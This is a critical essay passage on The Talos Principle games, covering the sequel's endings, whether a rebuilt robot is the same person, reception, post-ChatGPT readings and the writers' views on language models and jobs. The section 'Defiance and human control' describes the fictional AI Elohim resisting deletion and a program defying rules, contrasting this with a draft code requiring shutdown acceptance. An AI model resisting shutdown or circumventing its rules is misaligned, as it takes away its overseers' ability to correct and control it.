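| Ending | What 1k does | Who speaks over it | Some of the closing scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap of Faith | Uses the machine to learn the truth | Prometheus | Athena lays flowers on the grave of Trevor, a human engineer on Drennan's project |
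| Momentum Deferred | Shuts the machine down but leaves it standing | The Sphinx | The rivals for mayor argue; someone enters the dead Megastructure |
| Certain Fathoms in the Earth | Destroys the machine | Pandora | The mayor gives a speech; 1k kneels by a deer; Byron reaches for the stars |

Earlier decisions change details of the endings. If the player has saved Miranda, she goes on a date with Yaqut in the first and third endings. One contributor to the thread, Chika Ogiue, tested Leap of Faith in more than twenty playthroughs and found that purple ghosts of humans appear in it only when Byron is mayor. Players who refuse to join the expedition at all get a joke ending.

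Destroying the machine at the end of the game doesn't guarantee the permanent safety that a player who does so probably wanted, but even a delay matters. Apejron thinks the final choice is meaningless because Athena survives and everyone now knows that such a machine is possible, so somebody will rebuild it. That may be true, but rebuilding it could take a very long time, and a city with a new mayor, better maintenance and some practice at debating might handle the second machine better than the first.

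Jonas Kyratzes wrote on Reddit in June 2024 that the team had picked a canonical ending because the story needed one to continue, and he confirmed that Miranda is alive in it. His description of the third game, in which the robots have spread to the stars and live in abundance, fits the Leap of Faith ending much better than the other two.

### Is it still Sarabhai?

*Road to Elysium*, the sequel's expansion, starts from Miranda's return and brings back more of the dead. In *Orpheus Ascending*, the first of its three stories, 1k enters the damaged mind of Sarabhai, who died in a power plant explosion, and recovers pieces of her memory, including her love for her partner, Hypatia. The citizens then rebuild both robots and reunite them. The expansion's Epic Games Store page calls this Sarabhai's "second chance at life".

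Waking up gives Sarabhai a second chance only if the robot who wakes is Sarabhai, and not a new robot who remembers being her. Watching or questioning the robot wouldn't show which she is, because either one would greet Hypatia in the same way and sincerely say that she was Sarabhai.

Materialism only partly settles whether the rebuilt Sarabhai is the same person. If people have no souls, a builder who restores every part and all its workings has left nothing out. But materialists disagree about what keeps someone the same person over time. If Sarabhai was a particular body with an unbroken history, she died at the power plant and the citizens have made a very close copy. If she was a pattern of memory and character, she has come back, like a song played on a different piano. The robots seem to hold the second view. In some of the puzzles, 1k moves into an empty robot body and leaves the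 old one behind, and nobody treats this as a death.

The citizens could have used the same memories to build two Sarabhais, which is a problem for the pattern view. Each would have an equal claim to be her, but they couldn't both be her, because they would be two separate people who could lead separate lives. If neither would be her, then whether this robot is Sarabhai depends on whether another one exists, which is hard to believe. The philosopher Derek Parfit responded that identity isn't what we should care about. In his view, what matters in survival is that someone in the future carries on your memories, intentions and character, and the rebuilt Sarabhai does that whether or not she is strictly the same person.

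That also means Hypatia could come back only partly. 1k recovers fragments, and someone may have to fill the gaps. If the builders used Sarabhai's memories of Hypatia, for example, those parts would reflect how someone who adored her saw her, and might leave out some of her faults. It would then be more useful to ask how much of her came back than whether she did.

### "More human"

Jonas Kyratzes told Hilliard that the robots don't want to be post-human but "more human". In *Road to Elysium* they develop taste buds, learn about pleasure and find out how to have children. In its second story, *Isle of the Blessed*, Yaqut struggles through an exhibition of puzzles to impress Miranda, though she keeps telling him it doesn't matter, and discovers that he enjoys them. Devolver Digital's page for the game advertises a "post-human future", which is accurate only in that the old humans are gone.

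The robots, though, want more of what people enjoy about being human and are happy to do without most of the rest. Kyratzes says that some characters in the third game keep a humanoid shape and live fairly ordinary lives for billions of years, far longer than any human has lived. Their wish is reasonable, but it reflects an ideal of the good life more than it describes humanity.

The writers' case for optimism reflects the same ideal. Jonas Kyratzes complained to Engadget that science fiction keeps presenting gloom as daring when nearly every other story is gloomy too, and that this limits people's ability to imagine anything else. He told Game Rant that people have become afraid even of technologies that could help with climate change, such as nuclear power. This is a good argument against despair, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular machine will explode, which was the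 question that mattered in Noema's case.

Neither writer is neutral about the Goal. Jonas Kyratzes calls it catastrophic and considers every form of "eco-austerity" deeply anti-human. Verena Kyratzes says they tried very hard not to force their opinion on players, and her husband cites Alcatraz as proof that the Goal's defenders get sympathetic treatment. Alcatraz does, but the plot is less fair to them than the dialogue is. The city is running out of resources, the Goal turns out to be a misunderstanding that politicians exploited, and the player who destroys the machine leaves Byron longing for stars he will never reach. According to TV Tropes, the game at least subtly suggests that some growth is necessary. Players who merely shut the machine down see a message about "an ending without an ending", which Destructoid considers a passive-aggressive dig.

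Critics disagree about how much this matters. Eurogamer finds the writing often didactic, particularly in lines given to a child, but forgives this because the game challenges the shame and apathy that keep people from acting on climate change. Verena Kyratzes had told Engadget that gentleness was important to her because people close off when someone talks down to them. Sports Illustrated's *The Talos Principle 2 review* complains that the characters talk down to the player at every opportunity. The Separate Concerns blogger, by contrast, reports that the game changed his view of some important issues.

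Eurogamer's reviewer also thinks that the story and the thought experiments interfere with each other. When 1k finds the empty bodies, another character asks whether population growth would be good if new robots required no resources. The reviewer had already met the robot who builds the places where everyone sleeps, and wanted to talk about the coming housing shortage. That would have missed the point of the question, so the reviewer alternated between contradictory answers. But anyone deciding whether a city should grow ought to ask where people will sleep, and the conversation is too narrow if it doesn't allow that answer. PC Invasion's reviewer wanted more time in New Jerusalem, with its citizens and politics, which might have helped.

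### The announced third game

Players who collect every star in the sequel see Athena report an anomaly outside the galaxy that is older than the Big Bang and is waiting for humanity. Croteam has announced that *The Talos Principle III* will take place on this Anomaly, which some see as heaven and others as hell. Jonas Kyratzes told Hilliard that by then the robots will have built a world of abundance, equality and "freedom from necessity" among the stars.

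The writers told Digitally Downloaded that the new protagonist, unlike the newborn 1k, has already lived a life. He remembers only fragments of it and is trying to work out who he was. Everyone he meets on the Anomaly will have similar gaps in their memory.

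## Reception, and the writers' view of today's AI

Critics have received the whole series well. Metacritic, a website that averages reviewers' scores out of 100, gives these figures:

| Game | PC | PlayStation | Xbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Talos Principle* (2014) | 85 | 88 | – |
| *The Talos Principle 2* (2023) | 88 | 90 | 85 |
| *Reawakened* (2025) | 89 | – | – |

The sequel sold 100,000 copies in its first two and a half weeks. Its peak number of simultaneous players on Steam, the biggest online shop for PC games, was the highest of any game Devolver Digital published in 2023.

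The first game won the "Game, Special Class" award from the National Academy of Video Game Trade Reviewers, as Santos records, and GameTrailers named it the best puzzle or adventure game of its year. At the 2015 Independent Games Festival, it was a finalist for the grand prize and was nominated for its narrative. Markus Persson, who created *Minecraft*, rated the first game five out of five and said it had changed him. It also influenced the design of the 2016 puzzle game *The Turing Test*. New Game Network gave the sequel its 2023 awards for best story and best puzzle game.

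### Philosophy among the puzzles

Most reviewers of the first game liked its philosophy as well as its puzzles. Chris Suellentrop of the *New York Times* called it "one of the most literate and thoughtful games I've encountered". Arthur Gies of *Polygon* thought it raised serious questions about what people and the technology they create owe each other, without feeling like a philosophy lecture.

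Critics agreed less about whether the philosophy had anything to do with the puzzles. King (2015), in *The Talos Principle and the philosophical puzzle of being a philosophical puzzler*, complained that the story never connects with the game people have come to play. Milton suggests early on that the player may not need to finish all the puzzles, but the player can't act on this because early puzzles unlock the tools for later ones and the endings depend on solving them. In King's words, the story is "on a conference call in Boise while you're huffing Tetrominoes in Las Vegas". King attributes this separation to Croteam's apparent fear of losing players who dislike philosophy or hard puzzles, even though fans on Steam were already asking Kyratzes what they should read beforehand.

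Jed Pressgrove takes the opposite view in *The Talos Principle: I Think, Therefore I Solve*, writing that critics who can't see the connection "have explaining to do". Pressgrove finds some of the terminal texts tiresome, but thinks the game links puzzle-solving to a God-like human instinct for making order out of chaos. Kristopher Goorhuis makes a more practical argument in Strange Horizons' *The Talos Principle*. The robot is meant to be struggling too, so a player who is stuck and wandering about in confusion is still acting the part, unlike in most puzzle games.

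King is right that Milton's doubts don't affect where to put a jammer. Two players could reach opposite conclusions about the soul and solve every puzzle the same way. But "never" is too strong, because the game's optional stars sometimes require the player to question an assumption. Goorhuis found that a few of them break design rules he had taken to be fixed. Briggs (2023), in *The Talos Principle: Decoding Humanity*, had a similar experience in the tower, where some solutions exploit the game's physics in ways that feel "almost devious". Unlike the ordinary puzzles, these test a little of the independence that Drennan was looking for.

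The sequel moved much of the philosophy from the terminals into conversation, and its critics complained that the philosophy and the puzzles were too closely mixed rather than too separate. The reviewer for Sports Illustrated loved the puzzles but dismissed the rest as "middle-school essay philosophizing", and preferred the first game because it kept the two further apart. This reviewer also admits to switching off when anyone discusses the meaning of consciousness, however intelligently, so the verdict may not be much use to other players. Slant Magazine was more favorable but partly agreed, calling some of the dialogues "a tad basic for philosophy majors" but delightfully written. Will Borger of IGN found the game "thoughtful, heartfelt, and deeply moving", and PC Gamer, which gave it 89 out of 100, also praised it as thoughtful and human.

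The writers evidently knew that the philosophical talk might tire players. Rock Paper Shotgun quotes a robot who says early on, "We're here to solve this puzzle, not to discuss philosophy." Hunski told Gamereactor in 2024 that Croteam wants players to form their own opinions, which is presumably why the characters keep asking for them. Basic questions suit that purpose, since most players haven't studied philosophy. Straton's argument, which has a real gap, is short enough for a beginner to follow.

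### Who belongs to "we"

Tuckett (2017), a scholar of religion, wrote about the first game three years before Bosman's theological essay on the Turing test. His article in the journal *Implicit Religion*, *The Talos Principle: Philosophical and Religious Anthropology*, starts from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies the world as people experience it. Phenomenology, he writes, treats "What is man?" and "Who are Others?" as one question. The answer determines what sort of world "we" live in, which in turn determines what "we" count as religion. Tuckett asks whether this "we" includes robots and AI, and uses the game to explore how it could come to include them.

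Whether the programs belong to "we" affects how to interpret the wall messages. For example, the program 1w/Faith stops believing in Elohim. If the programs belong to "we", 1w/Faith has lost its religion and a scholar of religion could write about it, whereas otherwise the change is a technical problem in a piece of software.

Asking whether a machine belongs to the community might seem to avoid Straton's difficulty over whether Talos felt his wishes. People come to treat a stranger as one of their own by talking to him, quarrelling with him and getting used to him, without first inspecting his inner life. New Jerusalem takes in its new citizens in much the same way.

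A group can be wrong about whom it leaves out. Colonisers agreed that the people they ruled did not fully count, but their agreement didn't make it true. So being a person can't just mean being accepted by others. Something about the excluded person must make the exclusion a mistake, and the capacity to suffer is an obvious candidate. For a machine, this raises again the question of what Talos felt.

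### Reading the game after ChatGPT

Tuckett wrote when few people had had a long conversation with a machine. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and two essays from 2023 show how differently the same game could strike people who had used chatbots or worried about them.

An early review in Slant Magazine called the game "a Turing test in reverse", in which a human playing a robot tries to convince the game that he is more than a machine. Briggs, writing in April 2023 for the *Bowdoin Orient*, an American student newspaper, describes the robot as "our current cognitive rival". Computers had already beaten people at chess and were now writing villanelles, so Briggs asks what humans still have over machines. Briggs's answer is empathy and humility, based on a scene near the top of the tower where the player has to accept help from another robot.

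But the player's character is a program, and so is the Shepherd, who sacrifices itself to help. If the scene shows anything about empathy and humility, it shows that a machine could have them. Briggs may mean only that today's machines don't, which is reasonable, but a story about imaginary machines can't support that claim.

Schmidt first played the game in 2023, while waiting for the sequel, and suspected that it "hits a little differently now" than it did in 2014. Since then, image generators and chatbots had arrived, along with terrible wildfires and a pandemic that had killed nearly seven million people. Schmidt sees a better question in the game than what would make a robot human: how far could a human-made intelligence stand in for the real thing, and where would it fail? Schmidt doesn't want to replace anybody, but thinks the point of failure would be worth knowing.

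Schmidt answers that all artificial intelligence, however advanced, is "the stuff of mirrors and parrots", and that people should therefore perhaps worry as much about being imitated as about being replaced. The worry is sensible, because an employer who can't tell good work from a passable copy, or doesn't care, may accept the copy. The claim about *all* artificial intelligence is much harder to support from this game. Croteam's testing program, Bot, was certainly a parrot. The program that reaches the top of the tower has learned from human writing and its predecessors' notes, but people also learn from books and their elders, and nobody calls them parrots unless they never go beyond what they were taught.

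### Defiance and human control

People who write about the risks of AI seem to have taken little interest in the games. LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites that host much of the debate about those risks, appear to have no substantial discussion of the games, and neither does the research literature on AI ethics and safety. One reason may be that the series leaves out what worries these writers most. A virus kills humanity, and the machines that come afterwards are mostly gentle and well read. Jonas Kyratzes told Hilliard that his robots "just become people" and not "some sort of giant machine god that rules everything".

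Drennan's independence check would be a strange rule for a real AI company. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes a draft code that would require Microsoft's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Elohim breaks the first requirement by resisting deletion, and the program that climbs the tower breaks the second. Drennan could reward defiance because she wanted an heir and expected no living humans for it to harm, whereas Microsoft makes products for living people.

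### The writers on language models

The couple who write the series don't believe today's AI is the kind they have been writing about. In the interview with Digitally Downloaded, from late spring 2026, Jonas Kyratzes said there was little evidence that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could produce artificial general intelligence. If that changed, he said, people would have to confront a question already in the games, whether this life is all there is.

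In August 2026, Hilliard asked the couple about company bosses who say that the singularity, the point at which AI advances rapidly beyond human intelligence, has already arrived. Jonas called this "largely ludicrous". He finds the technology very impressive, but thinks many of the "quasi-religious claims" about it are meant to push up share prices. Verena compared language models to an incredibly intelligent version of the autocorrect on her phone.

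On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The next day, the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The comparison with autocorrect no longer describes well what these systems can do. Jonas's doubt about general intelligence is also harder to maintain, although a mathematical proof doesn't show that a system can do everything else.

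It doesn't show that Claude is conscious, either. Jonas treats intelligence and consciousness as one question when he tells Hilliard that language models aren't artificial intelligence "in the sense of conscious being". Many people in the field use "general intelligence" to mean only a very broad range of abilities, and a system could have those without feeling anything. Such a system wouldn't force anyone to think about materialism in the way Jonas expects, because a believer in souls could say that the machine calculates and that people do something more.

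The comparison with autocorrect can't settle the question of consciousness, as the series itself shows. Straton describes Talos in purely mechanical terms and still credits him with wishes. If a deflating description of the machinery could rule out a mind, it would rule out human minds too, since a brain is cells passing chemicals to one another. Milton uses the same trick when he brings up his string of tin cans. Verena could reply that the details matter, and that a system built to continue a text lacks something a person has. She may well be right, but she would need to say what it lacks.

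### Writing, jobs and blame

When Hilliard asked whether generative AI hinders creativity, Verena said yes. People outside Croteam have offered her rough drafts written by AI and asked her to fill in the gaps, but she finds that the bad sentences stick in her head. She had the same trouble years ago with level designers' placeholder text, so she is partly objecting to starting from bad sentences, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

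Jonas has "more complicated feelings". He has experimented with language models and will use one to find a rhyme or a word he can't remember. He compares them to a thesaurus, which helps writers find a word they already know but is a disaster if they swap in synonyms at random. But he thinks most uses are dangerous for writers, who need to be writing, and that companies hoping to replace their writers will fail because the results are bad. In practice, the two writers' views may not be very different.

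The headline of Hilliard's article quotes Verena calling generative AI "just a plagiarism machine that makes people lose their jobs". She had prefaced the remark with "in the current system that we have", and she was unhappy to be saying it. She likes reading about old panics, such as the fear that passenger trains would turn people's brains to paste, and wants to approach every new technology with an open mind. But she found herself agreeing with the people who fear generative AI, and she still hopes to be wrong.

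Jonas regards the loss of jobs to AI as "a labor issue", and asks why workers have become too weak to stop owners from getting rid of them. He says machine learning will benefit people if they use it for everyone's good, but will end badly if they use it so that five people can make a trillion dollars. Schmidt had come to much the same view in 2023, after hearing the science fiction writer Ted Chiang say in a talk that management, not technology, wants to replace people.

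This argument is convincing about jobs. A program that does half of an office's work could give all the staff a shorter week or put half of them out of work, and the program doesn't determine which. The argument may even be right about plagiarism, because a society could require AI companies to ask writers for permission and pay them.

The argument works less well for other harms. The sentences in Verena's head would be just as hard to get rid of in a fairer economy. Miranda's accidental death in the writers' second game doesn't fit the argument either. She died in a laboratory run by her parents, who had no shareholders and wanted only knowledge. A better-organised society might have sent an inspector, but only because the machine was already dangerous.
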